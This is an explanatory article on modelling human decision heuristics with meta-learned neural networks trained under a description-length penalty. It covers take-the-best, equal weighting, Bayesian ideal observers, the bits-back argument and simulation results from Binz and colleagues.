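# Meta-learned neural networks as models of human heuristics under limited resources

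## Heuristics, limited resources and learning to learn

People often make quick decisions using only part of the information they have and rules much simpler than those in statistics textbooks. Psychologists call these rules heuristics. In recent years, some cognitive scientists have studied heuristics by training small artificial neural networks on many related decision problems, restricting the networks' capacity, and comparing their choices with people's. Where the choices match, including the errors, these researchers argue that human heuristics are good solutions for a mind with limited resources. Their work applies a machine learning technique called meta-learning to an old dispute in psychology about rationality. If their argument is right about people, it may also apply to the shortcuts that appear in trained AI systems.

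### Two films, several ways to choose

*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, by Binz, Gershman and colleagues, begins with a choice between two films. Film A has the higher average rating on a website the viewer trusts. Film B has a director the viewer knows and won the Oscar for best picture. The viewer knows from experience that the rating is the best guide to what they will enjoy.

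The validity of an attribute, or cue, is the share of correct choices it gives among the pairs in which it favours one option over the other. Suppose the rating has a validity of 0.9, the director 0.8 and the Oscar 0.6. A viewer who weighs all three cues can turn these validities into odds: 9 to 1 for A from the rating, 4 to 1 for B from the director and 1.5 to 1 for B from the Oscar. If the cues err independently, the odds multiply, so B's two cues together give 6 to 1. The overall odds are then 9 to 6 in favour of A, which is a 60 percent probability that A is the better choice. This procedure is called naive Bayes.

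With the single-cue rule, the viewer looks only at the rating and picks the same film, A, with far less work. Equal weighting gives every cue the same weight and counts how many favour each film. Two cues favour B and one favours A, so the viewer watches B.

If the Oscar's validity rises from 0.6 to 0.7, weighing all the cues narrowly favors B, because the two weaker cues together now outweigh the strongest one. A strategy that allows this is compensatory. A strategy is noncompensatory if no combination of less important cues can overrule a more important one, as with the single-cue rule. Weights can also be noncompensatory. With validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rating outweighs the other two cues together, so a viewer who weighs all the cues and a viewer who uses only the best cue that separates the films will always agree.

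The best-known rule of this family is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) described it for questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. Someone who knows both recalls the most valid cue, for instance whether the city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and stops searching. Otherwise the person goes on to the next cue, and guesses if the cues run out. Among German cities of more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue had a validity of 87 percent and separated 30 percent of the pairs. The cue of being the national capital was never wrong but separated only 2 percent. When cues are continuous, like an average rating, two options almost never tie on the first one, so take-the-best reduces to the single-cue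 rule.

These rules all fit the definition of heuristics in *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011): "efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information."

### Errors, or a good fit to the world?

Researchers disagree about whether ignoring information is a fault. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used heuristics to explain mistakes. They argued that people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles the category, a heuristic they called representativeness. This heuristic ignores how common the category is. For example, people may think a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, even though there are many more farmers.

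In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the proportions were reversed. By probability theory, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Both even gave an estimate of 50 percent for a sketch written to contain no relevant information. Yet when people were given no sketch, they used the proportions correctly. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general, but their evidence was about where heuristics go wrong.

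Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues objected to the method as well as the conclusion. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, complain that virtually every experiment in the rival programme set out to show people violating some law of logic or probability, and that labels such as "representativeness" had replaced models definite enough to compute a choice. Take-the-best is such a model, so one can test how often it is right. Gigerenzer's group also judges a heuristic only by how often it gives the correct answer in a particular environment, whereas Tversky and Kahneman count a departure from probability theory as an error.

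Some of the dispute comes from the choice of problem. In the engineers-and-lawyers task, the experimenter supplies the proportions, so people can apply probability theory to known quantities. When people judge city size, no one tells them how valid each cue is. Doing well on problems like this does not excuse the error in the engineers-and-lawyers task, but that error is only weak evidence of how well people do when they aren't given such information.

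### When less information predicts better

The simple rules in Gigerenzer's programme did surprisingly well. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that use all the cues, including multiple regression, on questions about the populations of German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat them all in accuracy and speed. A later comparison by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein covered 20 prediction problems, from high-school dropout rates to biology. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression fitted the known data best, but that take-the-best and equal weighting (which they call tallying) both predicted new cases better. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the other two. Binz and colleagues describe the result on the same problems as a tie between take-the-best and regression, so it is safer to say that take-the-best matches or beats regression.

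The result has survived one serious challenge. In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible learning methods, and found it competitive only when the training sample was small, up to about 40 percent of the cities. In 2006, Brighton pointed out that they had scored the models partly on the cities used for training, which favours models that memorise. When Brighton scored them only on unseen cities, take-the-best was more accurate than the others at every sample size.

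How can throwing information away help? The usual answer splits the error of a prediction into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

When we fit the same kind of model to many samples from the same source, bias is how far the average of the fitted models lies from the truth, and variance is how much the individual fits scatter around that average. A flexible model has little bias because it can take almost any shape, but with few data it also fits the random noise in the sample, which gives it high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with invented temperature data whose true course over the year is a cubic curve. From samples of 30 noisy readings, a quadratic predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can match a cubic exactly. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and each estimate adds variance, whereas take-the-best needs only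 an order of cues and equal weighting needs only their directions.

The advantage therefore holds only under some conditions. In one artificial environment built by Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best had no bias but still lost to a variant that allowed for overlap between cues. In another, it beat that variant. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases. Analytical work by Hogarth and Karelaia suggests, as a rough guide, that take-the-best and equal weighting both do well when there are few observations relative to cues. Take-the-best does well when the cues differ greatly in validity, and equal weighting does well when their validities are similar.

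### Where do heuristics come from?

Gigerenzer's group describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of many heuristics, each suited to some environments. This account does not explain where the heuristics come from or how a person facing a new problem knows which one to use, and Binz and colleagues build their work on these two questions. Tversky and Kahneman do not answer them either, since they infer their heuristics from the errors people make. Experiments on whether people use take-the-best have given mixed results.

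Herbert Simon proposed in the middle of the last century that psychology should study bounded rationality, meaning sensible behaviour by agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power. His example was satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the abilities of the agent as the other. The idea of bounded rationality was influential but loose, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein recall Simon remarking that one could "fit a lot of things into it by foresight and hindsight."

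Bounded optimality is a stricter version of Simon's bounded rationality. It is defined for a particular machine, with a given memory and speed, and a particular environment, meaning the distribution of tasks the machine will face. These correspond to the two blades of Simon's scissors. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has higher average performance in that environment. It may still make mistakes that a better machine would avoid.

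Resource rationality is the corresponding view of people, that they make the best use of their limited computational resources. Modellers often look for the strategy with the highest expected performance after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. This goes further than the older idea that people trade some accuracy for less effort, because the model has to specify the best use of a given amount of resources, and people may fail to match it. Lieder and colleagues showed in 2017, for example, that take-the-best can be the rational choice when there is little time to execute a strategy. The weakness of the approach is that theorists choose which resource is limited. They have used memory, thinking time and physical effort, and a theorist who can pick the limit after seeing the behaviour can make a great deal of behaviour look optimal.

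The less-is-more results are also in tension with explaining heuristics by limited resources. If a simple rule predicts better than a complicated one, even a mind with unlimited resources would gain nothing from the complicated one, so limits are not needed to explain why people use the simple rule. How far this reasoning holds depends on what an ideal learner would do with the same data.

### The ideal learner

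Bayesian inference is the standard account of ideal learning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the example of a biologist who has found a new species of insect. She has measured three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next.

She needs a prior and a likelihood beforehand. The prior is her belief about the species' mean length before she measures anything. In this made-up world, the mean lengths of insect species centre on 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3. The likelihood is how probable the measurements would be for any given species mean. Here, individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, her belief about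 the species mean after seeing the data.

The three specimens average 14.3 centimetres, but the prior still pulls the posterior mean slightly toward 10, to 13.8. The measurements get about 87 percent of the weight and the prior 13 percent; after a single measurement, the prior would have had 31 percent. Her forecast for the next insect is 13.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of about 2.3, which covers both her remaining uncertainty about the species and the variation between individuals.

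Two well-known human errors fall on this scale. A biologist who ignored the prior and answered 14.3 would show base-rate neglect, the error found in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment. One who barely moved from 10 would show conservatism, which is giving new evidence too little weight.

Averaged over all the species she might meet, no other way of forecasting scores better than this one, if the score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened (Aitchison, 1975). In the less-is-more results, regression lost to take-the-best because it had to estimate its weights from scratch on few data. A Bayesian learner with the right prior already knows which weights are plausible and does not overfit noise in the sample, so on average extra cues cannot hurt her. Parpart and colleagues (2018) formally linked heuristics to Bayesian inference by deriving them from it with an infinitely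 strong prior. An ideal observer, meaning a Bayesian who knows the structure of the task and has no resource limit, is therefore harder for a heuristic to beat than regression is.

Few real problems come with a known prior, and the computation needed to find a posterior grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### Learning to learn

Meta-learning avoids both obstacles. The researcher trains a neural network to forecast well across many problems of the same kind, instead of writing down the prior and applying Bayes' rule.

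The usual choice is a recurrent network. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the weighted activations of the units that feed into it. In a recurrent network, the activations at one step are also part of the input at the next. The network receives the biologist's measurements one at a time, so its activations after the third depend on all three. It then forecasts the next insect's length by giving an expected value and a standard deviation.

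Training has a slow outer loop and a fast inner loop. In the outer loop, the researcher repeatedly draws a species from the environment and feeds its insects to the network one by one. Each forecast scores higher the more probability it gave to the next length, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have raised the score. The inner loop takes place within a single species, where the weights stay fixed and only the activations change as measurements arrive. At the start of training, the forecasts are random and do not improve as the network sees more insects. By the end, they improve with each species' measurements, even for species that never came up in training. The outer loop has produced a learning procedure that runs in the activations.

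Bayesian forecasting maximises the score, so training pushes the network toward Bayesian inference, though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training gets there, but in practice it often comes close. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compared trained recurrent networks with the exact Bayesian solution and found that their behaviour was virtually indistinguishable and their sequences of internal states approximately matched. The method needs only examples from the environment, not a formula for the prior, so one could train a network on real decision problems like the 20 that Czerlinski and colleagues collected and use it as a standard for human choices.

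Animals also learn to learn. Harlow showed in the 1940s that monkeys get better at learning new tasks after enough practice on similar ones. Researchers who use meta-learning to model human heuristics make no claim about this process. They use meta-learning as a tool, and only the finished network represents the human decision-maker.

A trained network with ample capacity behaves much like an ideal observer, so there is little reason to expect it to use shortcuts. There is more reason to expect them from bounded meta-learned inference (BMI), the model that Binz and colleagues proposed, because its training penalizes the network's complexity.

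## Theory: what training under a capacity limit produces

BMI training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the prediction loss that any meta-learned predictor minimises. Alone, this term drives a network toward the ideal observer. The second term penalises the network's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its weights, and drives the network toward simpler procedures.

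### The prediction loss

Binz and colleagues train their networks on sequences of ten choices between two options. In the film example, each sequence would cover a different viewer, who cares to different degrees about the rating, the director and the Oscar. The network receives the cues for two films and estimates the probability that the viewer will prefer film A. It then receives the viewer's actual preference and moves to the next pair. After ten pairs, the researchers draw a new viewer.

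The loss on each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The training loss adds up the ten choices and averages over tasks from the environment:

loss(Θ) = average over tasks of [−log p(c₁) − log p(c₂) − … − log p(c₁₀)]

Θ stands for all the network's weights, and p(c₁) is the probability that a network with these weights assigns to the first outcome. From the second choice on, the network can use the earlier outcomes. A network that always answers 50 percent has a loss of 10 × 0.693, or 6.93.

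### Why an unlimited network becomes Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why this loss favours Bayesian prediction. Their short algebraic argument can omit the cues because the network receives them but does not predict them.

Write θ for a task, P(θ) for how often it comes up in the environment, and c for a whole sequence of outcomes. Task θ produces the sequence c with probability P(c|θ). The network gives this sequence the probability q(c), the product of its ten predictions along the way, so its loss on the sequence is −log q(c). The average loss is

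loss = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_c P(c|θ) × [−log q(c)]

Nobody tells the network which task it is in, so q(c) does not depend on θ. One can therefore add up over the tasks first. This gives P(c), the overall frequency of the sequence c in training, and the loss becomes

loss = −Σ_c P(c) log q(c)

Adding and subtracting the logarithm of P(c) splits this into two parts:

loss = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c) + Σ_c P(c) log [P(c) / q(c)]

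The part on the left is the entropy of the environment, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes remain even to someone who knows the environment perfectly. Changing the network's weights cannot reduce it. The part on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes it as the excess loss, the amount by which a predictor does worse than the Bayesian one.

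P is the Bayesian predictor because it averages over the tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability given the outcomes so far. Its probability for the next outcome is the weighted average of that outcome's probability under each task. The biologist made the same calculation when she weighted the possible mean lengths of her insect species.

A hypothetical environment with two coins shows how training data come to reflect Bayes' rule. One coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, the other 20 percent, and both are equally common. Out of 200 training sequences, about 100 start with heads, about 80 of them from the first coin. The next flip lands heads in about 64 of these 80 sequences and 4 of the other 20. That is 68 of the 100, the same 68 percent that Bayes' rule gives. The network only has to match the frequencies in its training data because, as Ortega and colleagues write, the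 samples are already "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

On that second flip, the lowest average loss is 0.627, which is the entropy. A network that predicts 80 percent, as if the first flip had settled which coin it was, has a loss of 0.667. One that ignores the first flip and predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.693. Their excess losses, 0.040 and 0.066, are the KL divergences.

### How close trained networks come

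For the result to hold, some setting of the network's weights must produce the Bayesian predictions, and training must find that setting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates these two conditions for in-context learning, in which a network adapts to a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, so size is rarely the obstacle. It is harder to be sure that training will find the right weights. In their 2023 overview, Binz and colleagues mention a study by Wang and colleagues in which meta-learning did not find the Bayesian solution.

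*Principles of Human Learning* (Binz, 2021) compares the network with a Bayesian learner on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to predict a number from a weighted sum of cues, with new weights for every task. With two cues, the network's loss was practically identical to the exact Bayesian learner's. The difference was minimal with four cues, but with eight the network did clearly worse, even with 512 hidden units (the units whose activations carry information from one step to the next). The dissertation's studies of human choice use at most four cues, so the unlimited network is a reasonable approximation of a Bayesian learner there. With many cues, a shortfall from Bayesian performance could come from imperfect training instead of a limit the modeller intended.

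In some environments in the decision studies, Binz and colleagues list the cues in order of importance, or flip them so that a higher value always counts in an option's favour. A network trained in such an environment can exploit this, but their "ideal observer" can't, because it starts every task with the same prior over cue weights, whatever the environment. Binz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes it slightly less than ideal. By the theorem, an unlimited network approaches the Bayesian learner for its own environment, and in these cases that learner is better than the "ideal observer".

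### A charge on the weights

In an ordinary network, each weight is a single number, such as 0.73. In BMI, each weight is a bell curve with a centre and a width, and the network draws the weight's actual value from the curve. Training adjusts the centres and widths. Call all these curves together q(Θ), and let p(Θ) be a distribution over weights that the researcher fixes before training starts. BMI minimises

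average loss of networks drawn from q(Θ) + β × KL[q(Θ) || p(Θ)]

The KL divergence here compares two distributions over weights, whereas the one in the derivation above compares two distributions over outcomes. It grows as training moves the curves away from p or makes them narrower. When β = 0, the penalty disappears, which leaves meta-learned inference (MI), the version of the model with no capacity limit.

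The KL divergence can be read as a number of bits because of the "bits-back" argument, which Hinton and van Camp published in 1993 and Binz sets out in steps. In this argument, a sender wants to transmit data to a receiver in as few bits as possible. Both know the network's architecture and the distribution p. The sender can first transmit the weights and then only the part of the data that the network fails to predict. The length of the second message is the prediction loss, up to a change of units. The first message can be shorter than the weights' many digits suggest, because most of those digits hardly affect the predictions.

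As an invented example, suppose that p makes 1,024 values of a weight equally likely, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and that 64 of these values work equally well. The sender can pick any of the 64 at random, which takes 6 random bits. Instead of tossing a coin six times, the sender takes these bits from another message that the receiver also wants. The receiver decodes the weight and the data, reruns the sender's training procedure to find the same 64 candidates, and recovers the 6 bits from the sender's pick. The 10 bits that name the weight therefore also deliver 6 bits of the other message. The net length is 4 bits, which is exactly the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the 64 values and one over all 1,024.

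The number of bits a weight uses depends on how precisely the task requires it to be set. This would range from zero for a weight that could take any value to the full 10 bits for one that has to take an exact value.

The theory does not assume that brains send such messages. Binz and Endres (2019), who earlier applied the same penalty to choices between slot machines in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, interpret the KL term as a theoretical limit on how far the weights could be compressed. A real device or brain might need much more storage.

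### How the charge switches weights off

The penalty on a weight depends on the choice of p. Binz and colleagues use a p that favours weights near zero, and they set each curve's width in proportion to its centre. A curve with a centre of 2 and 10 percent noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The penalty falls as the percentage of noise rises, so training pushes toward noisy weights. Heavy noise would ruin the predictions if the weight had a large centre, but it does no harm if the centre is zero, because the noise is proportional to the centre. Training therefore moves the weights that contribute little to zero and keeps only those that improve the predictions enough to outweigh their penalty. Statisticians call a p with this effect sparsity-inducing.

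According to the approximation formula in the paper's appendix, a weight with 10 percent noise adds about 4.2 bits to the description length compared with a weight that is switched off, and a weight with 1 percent noise adds about 7.6 bits. By the equations given there, a network for four cues has about 52,000 weights. In the simulations, the penalty is the description length multiplied by β = 0.01. The network could switch off every weight and guess, for a loss of 6.93, so it never benefits from a penalty larger than that. This limits the description length to 693 natural-log units, or about 1,000 bits, which is enough for fewer than 240 of the 52,000 weights at 10 percent noise. The penalty is therefore severe, at least if the published objective is taken at face value.

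However, the number of bits is meaningful only as a difference between networks, for example that one takes 200 fewer bits to describe than another. The p that Binz and colleagues chose does not add up to one, so it is not a proper probability distribution and does not define a real code. The formula therefore gives the KL divergence only up to an unknown constant.

### The same charge as a prior

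The equation can also be interpreted without assuming a limited resource. In this interpretation, the network's weights are unknown quantities, p is the prior over them, and the training tasks are data. When β = 1 and the loss is summed over all the data, optimizing the objective is a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference over the weights. Binz and Endres show that other values of β amount to assuming a different amount of data. In the BMI objective, β is then the reciprocal of the number of tasks the learner is assumed to have seen. A β of 0.001 corresponds to 1,000 tasks and a β of 0.01 to 100, regardless of how many tasks the researchers used in training.

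Under one reading, a person with a high β behaves simply because they have little room to store a decision procedure; under the other, because they have a strong bias toward simple procedures and too little experience to overcome it. Binz and Endres use both readings, suggesting that some people may do better because they have met more problems of the same kind, and they leave distinguishing the two to future work. The mathematics cannot distinguish them, which weakens any claim that the networks' success is evidence of limited resources.

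Parpart and colleagues derived heuristics from Bayesian inference using a prior over the weights of the cues, such as how much a film's rating counts. The prior in BMI is instead over the connections of the network that learns these weights.

### An invented example with three strategies

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of β. Suppose a network could end up with one of three strategies. It could learn a separate weight for every cue, with a loss of 4.0 over ten trials and a description length of 300. It could rely on a single cue, with a loss of 4.5 and a description length of 50. Or it could guess, with a loss of 6.93 and a description length of 0. Losses of 4.0 and 4.5 correspond to typical probabilities of 67 and 64 percent for the actual outcomes.

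| Strategy | Loss | Length | Total at β = 0.001 | Total at β = 0.01 | Total at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | 4.0 | 300 | **4.30** | 7.00 | 34.00 |
| Single cue | 4.5 | 50 | 4.55 | **5.00** | 9.50 |
| Guessing | 6.93 | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 | **6.93** |

Full weighting is best at the lowest penalty per unit of length (β), the single cue at the middle one, and guessing at the highest. Going from a single cue to full weighting adds 250 units of length and reduces the loss by 0.5, or 0.002 per unit, so full weighting is best only when β is below 0.002. Going from guessing to a single cue adds 50 units and reduces the loss by 2.43, or about 0.049 per unit, so the single cue is best when β is between 0.002 and about 0.049.

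In this example, the single cue wins because it predicts nearly as well as full weighting, though never better, and is much shorter. In the less-is-more results of Gigerenzer's group, by contrast, the simple rule predicted new cases better.

Binz and Endres point out that setting β implicitly caps the description length, which connects the model to bounded optimality. But training with a penalty on length can miss some strategies that are optimal for a machine of fixed size. For example, a fourth strategy with a loss of 4.4 and a length of 200 would be the best program available on a machine with room for 200 units, but no value of β selects it. At β = 0.002, its total is 4.8, while full weighting and the single cue tie at 4.6. At any other β, one of those two beats it by more.

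Real training adjusts thousands of weights in small steps rather than choosing from a fixed set of options. It starts from a network that the researchers have already trained without a capacity penalty, and the penalty's weight, β, rises gradually to its final value over the first half of the run. The theory does not determine β for a given person, so researchers try seven values from 0 to 0.1 and keep the one that best fits the person's choices.

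The description length in BMI is that of the network that *learns* how much each cue counts, so heuristics are simple in a different sense than usual. After each trial, the network outputs an estimated weight for every cue. A fixed formula outside the network, which doesn't count toward the length, then multiplies the cues by these weights and adds them up. A single-cue rule corresponds to weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and equal weighting to (1, 1, 1, 1). Neither rule reduces the work of choosing by looking up fewer cues, as take-the-best does. Each is simple if a network with few connections can produce its weights, which depends on the environment. If the most important cue always comes first, the network can favour the first cue without learning anything. If its position varies, the network has to find it from feedback, which takes more connections.

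### Which resource is limited?

Description length is one of several resources that a modeller might restrict. Binz and colleagues, following the information theorist Thomas Cover, distinguish the bits needed to write an algorithm down from the time, space or effort needed to run it. For example, a chess program that tries every sequence of moves to the end of the game is short, but no computer could finish running it. A table of the best move for every position would give a move at once but would be too large for any computer to store.

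Most resource-rational models limit the resources used to run an algorithm. Lieder and colleagues, for instance, subtract a penalty for the time a strategy takes. Other models approximate Bayesian inference by drawing random samples, and drawing fewer samples takes less time but gives rougher answers. Others use rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that studies how well one can do with a limited number of bits. These models may limit the bits used to store the options, or the bits by which a choice can depart from a default.

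Modellers have also limited the number of hidden units. In *Bayesian models and neural networks*, Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe a network with two hidden units that Dasgupta and colleagues trained in 2020 to estimate posterior probabilities. The network is limited by its size rather than by a penalty per bit, and it is too small to match Bayesian inference on every problem. Because training minimises the average error over the problems in the environment, the network becomes most accurate on the problems that were most common in training.

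| What the modeller limits | How | What it would cost a person |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | A price per bit on the network's weights | Storing the procedure for learning and deciding |
| Hidden units | A smaller network | Holding intermediate results while working on a problem |
| Computation time | A price per step, or fewer samples | Time and effort on each decision |
| Memory for stimuli | A cap on the bits that describe the options | Keeping the cues' values precisely in mind |
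| Departure from a default | A cap on the bits by which choices differ from a habit | Overriding the habit |

With little time, the film viewer might check the rating and stop. With little memory for stimuli, the viewer might remember a rating of 8.3 only as "good", but could still consider all three cues. With a short description length, the viewer could look up every cue and remember it exactly, but would have only a crude method for working out how much each one matters.

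In a network, the limits are harder to separate. About 49,000 of the 52,000 weights in the four-cue network connect its 128 hidden units to one another, and halving the number of hidden units would remove three quarters of these. Using fewer hidden units therefore also shortens the network's description. A strong enough penalty on the weights can also leave some hidden units with no connections, effectively removing them. If a small network and a heavily penalized one both reproduce a human error, this alone is not enough to tell which resource is limited in people.

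The distinction also affects how to test the theory. Binz and colleagues suggest putting people under cognitive load, such as a second task, and checking whether their choices shift toward those of simpler networks. But a second task takes up attention and working memory for a few minutes, and it is not obvious why that would shorten a procedure the person learned long before. Time pressure raises the same problem, since a network with a high β takes as many steps per choice as one with a low β.

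### Does optimising under limits defeat its own purpose?

Gigerenzer and Todd objected in 1999 to modelling limited minds as optimisers. A viewer who wants to stop looking up information about films at the best moment, for example, has to estimate what the next review is likely to add and compare it with the effort of reading it. This can take at least as much computation as finding the best film with all the information. In Binz and colleagues' summary of the objection, a model defeats its own purpose if it makes a mind with limited resources solve a harder problem to save those resources.

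They reply that BMI does its optimising beforehand, through a computationally intensive search during meta-learning on many tasks. When the trained network is given a new task, it only updates its activations and does not compare strategies or calculate a stopping point. Griffiths and colleagues call this kind of saving amortisation, because the computation done for earlier inferences reduces the computation needed for each new one, much as a company spreads the cost of a machine over its years of use.

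This answers the objection as far as single decisions go. A person could behave in a resource-rational way without ever working out what is resource-rational. But the search still has to happen at some point, and it takes a lot of experience. Binz and colleagues ran a million training steps with 32 tasks each, for a total of 320 million choices with feedback. To make that many, a person would have to make seven or eight choices a minute, day and night, for 80 years. Part of the search could have happened through evolution, over many lifetimes, and people may learn from far fewer examples than gradient descent does. Binz and colleagues leave open whether the adaptation comes from evolution, individual experience or both.

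The reply is weaker for a person who meets a new kind of problem. Binz and colleagues train a separate network for each environment: one for ordered cues, one for cues with known directions and one for cues with no known order or direction. Each network needs few resources to decide in its own environment, but nothing in the model picks the right network when the environment changes. They suggest that a single network could receive a description of the environment at the start of each task, so that this choice would also be learned in the earlier training. That training would then have to cover every kind of environment the person might face, including those described in the instructions of a psychology experiment.

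## Simulations: which heuristics the limited networks discover

Binz and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three environments: one with cues ranked by importance, one with cues whose directions were known, and one with neither kind of information. With the penalty on description length set at β = 0.01, the networks learned the single-cue rule in the ranked environment, equal weighting in the known-direction environment, and neither heuristic in the third.

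### How the tasks are made

Each task consists of ten choices between two options. For each new task, the researchers draw four cue weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network has to infer these weights from the outcomes. For each choice, they draw the cue values of both options from normal distributions. They let the cues correlate, in a different pattern for each task, because real cues are often partly redundant.

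The probability that option A is the better one is

p(A is better) = Φ(w·x / (√2 σ))

Here x lists the differences between A and B on the four cues, and w·x is their weighted sum. Φ turns this sum into a probability, which is 50 percent for a sum of zero and nearly 100 percent for a large positive sum. The noise σ makes outcomes less predictable, and the √2 is there because each option has its own noise. Binz and colleagues set σ so that the ideal observer is right 85 percent of the time on the tenth choice.

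Most earlier studies used yes-or-no cues. Binz and colleagues chose continuous ones, partly because many real attributes, such as a film's average rating, are continuous, and partly because continuous cues make strategies easier to tell apart. They calculated that if each cue were only "high" or "low", distinguishing the single-cue rule from the ideal observer would take roughly four times as many tasks.

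For the ranked environment, the researchers sort the cues by the absolute size of their weights. The first cue therefore always matters most, but the network still has to learn from feedback whether a high value on that cue is good or bad. For the known-direction environment, they flip every cue with a negative weight and leave the order random.

Even when the cues are sorted, the others can together outweigh the best one. Four weights drawn this way and sorted by size average about 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose these are the true weights, and option A leads by 0.5 on the first cue and trails by 0.5 on each of the others. The weighted sum is 0.75 − 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.15 = −0.15, which slightly favours B, while the single-cue rule picks A. A network that uses only the first cue in this environment therefore loses some accuracy.

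### Measuring how unequal the weights are

Binz and colleagues need a way to say whether the network's estimated weights amount to a heuristic, and they borrow one from economics. The Gini coefficient usually describes how unequally a country's income is distributed. Here it describes how unequally a strategy distributes weight over the cues:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of weights, counting each pair twice, and d is the number of cues. The formula uses the absolute values of the weights.

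Equal weighting, with weights [1, 1, 1, 1], gives G = 0 because every difference between weights is zero. For the single-cue rule, with weights [1, 0, 0, 0], the 1 differs from each of the three zeros. Counting each pair twice gives 6, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so G = 0.75. This is the highest possible value with four cues, because the maximum for d cues is 1 − 1/d, which approaches 1 as d grows. The weights 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 from the example above give about 0.30.

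The coefficient is the same whichever cue gets all the weight, so a network that relied on the least important cue would also score 0.75. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so a network close to guessing could score the same as a confident one. It also doesn't depend on their signs, so weights of [1, 1, −1, −1] score 0, the same as a rule that adds up the cues, although the two would choose quite differently.

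Binz and colleagues therefore add a second check. They write each heuristic as a model with one adjustable weight. The model multiplies this weight by either a single cue difference or the sum of all four, and passes the result through Φ. They measure the KL divergence between each heuristic's choice probabilities and the network's.

### Three environments, three results

The Gini coefficients came out as follows for BMI with β = 0.01, for MI, which has no limit, and for the ideal observer.

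| Environment | BMI (β = 0.01) | MI (no limit) | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues ranked by importance | Close to the maximum throughout | Leans toward the maximum early, then spreads out | Spread over the whole range |
| Directions known | Close to 0 throughout | Leans toward 0 early, then rises | Spread over the whole range |
| Neither | Spread over the whole range | Spread over the whole range | Spread over the whole range |

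The KL check was consistent with this. BMI's predictions were closer to those of the single-cue rule in the ranked environment, closer to those of equal weighting in the known-direction environment, and about equally far from both in the third.

The comparison between BMI and MI is the most informative because the two networks differ only in the penalty. Both trained in the same environment and could exploit the order or the directions of the cues, but MI did not end up with a heuristic in either case. Binz and colleagues conclude that adaptation to the environment does not produce heuristics without a limit on resources. The ideal observer is a poorer comparison because it ignores the order and the directions, and the heuristics can beat it in the first few trials.

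### Why the unlimited network starts near a heuristic

Bayesian inference explains MI's early lean toward equal weighting. In the known-direction environment, a learner without feedback knows that all four weights are positive but has no reason to think that one is larger than another. Its best estimate of every weight is about 0.8, the average size of a number drawn from the bell curve, so even a learner with no limits would weight the cues equally on the first choice. As outcomes show that some cues matter more than others, the unlimited network's estimates move apart. The limited network's estimates stay close together, so it makes little use of this evidence.

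In the ranked environment, a learner without feedback knows which weight is probably largest but not the sign of any weight. Each outcome changes the estimate of a weight roughly in proportion to that weight's variance beforehand. Before any feedback, the variance is about 2.5 for the first cue, 1.0 for the second, 0.4 for the third and 0.1 for the last. Early outcomes therefore mostly change the estimate for the first cue, and the learner's weights look somewhat like those of the single-cue rule. As later outcomes provide information about the other weights, the unlimited network starts to use them.

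So the environment alone makes each heuristic a reasonable first guess, and the penalty explains why the network keeps using it. This also helps explain why even a heavily penalised network has to do some learning in the third environment. No fixed set of weights is a good first guess there, so a network that never learned from the outcomes would do no better than chance.

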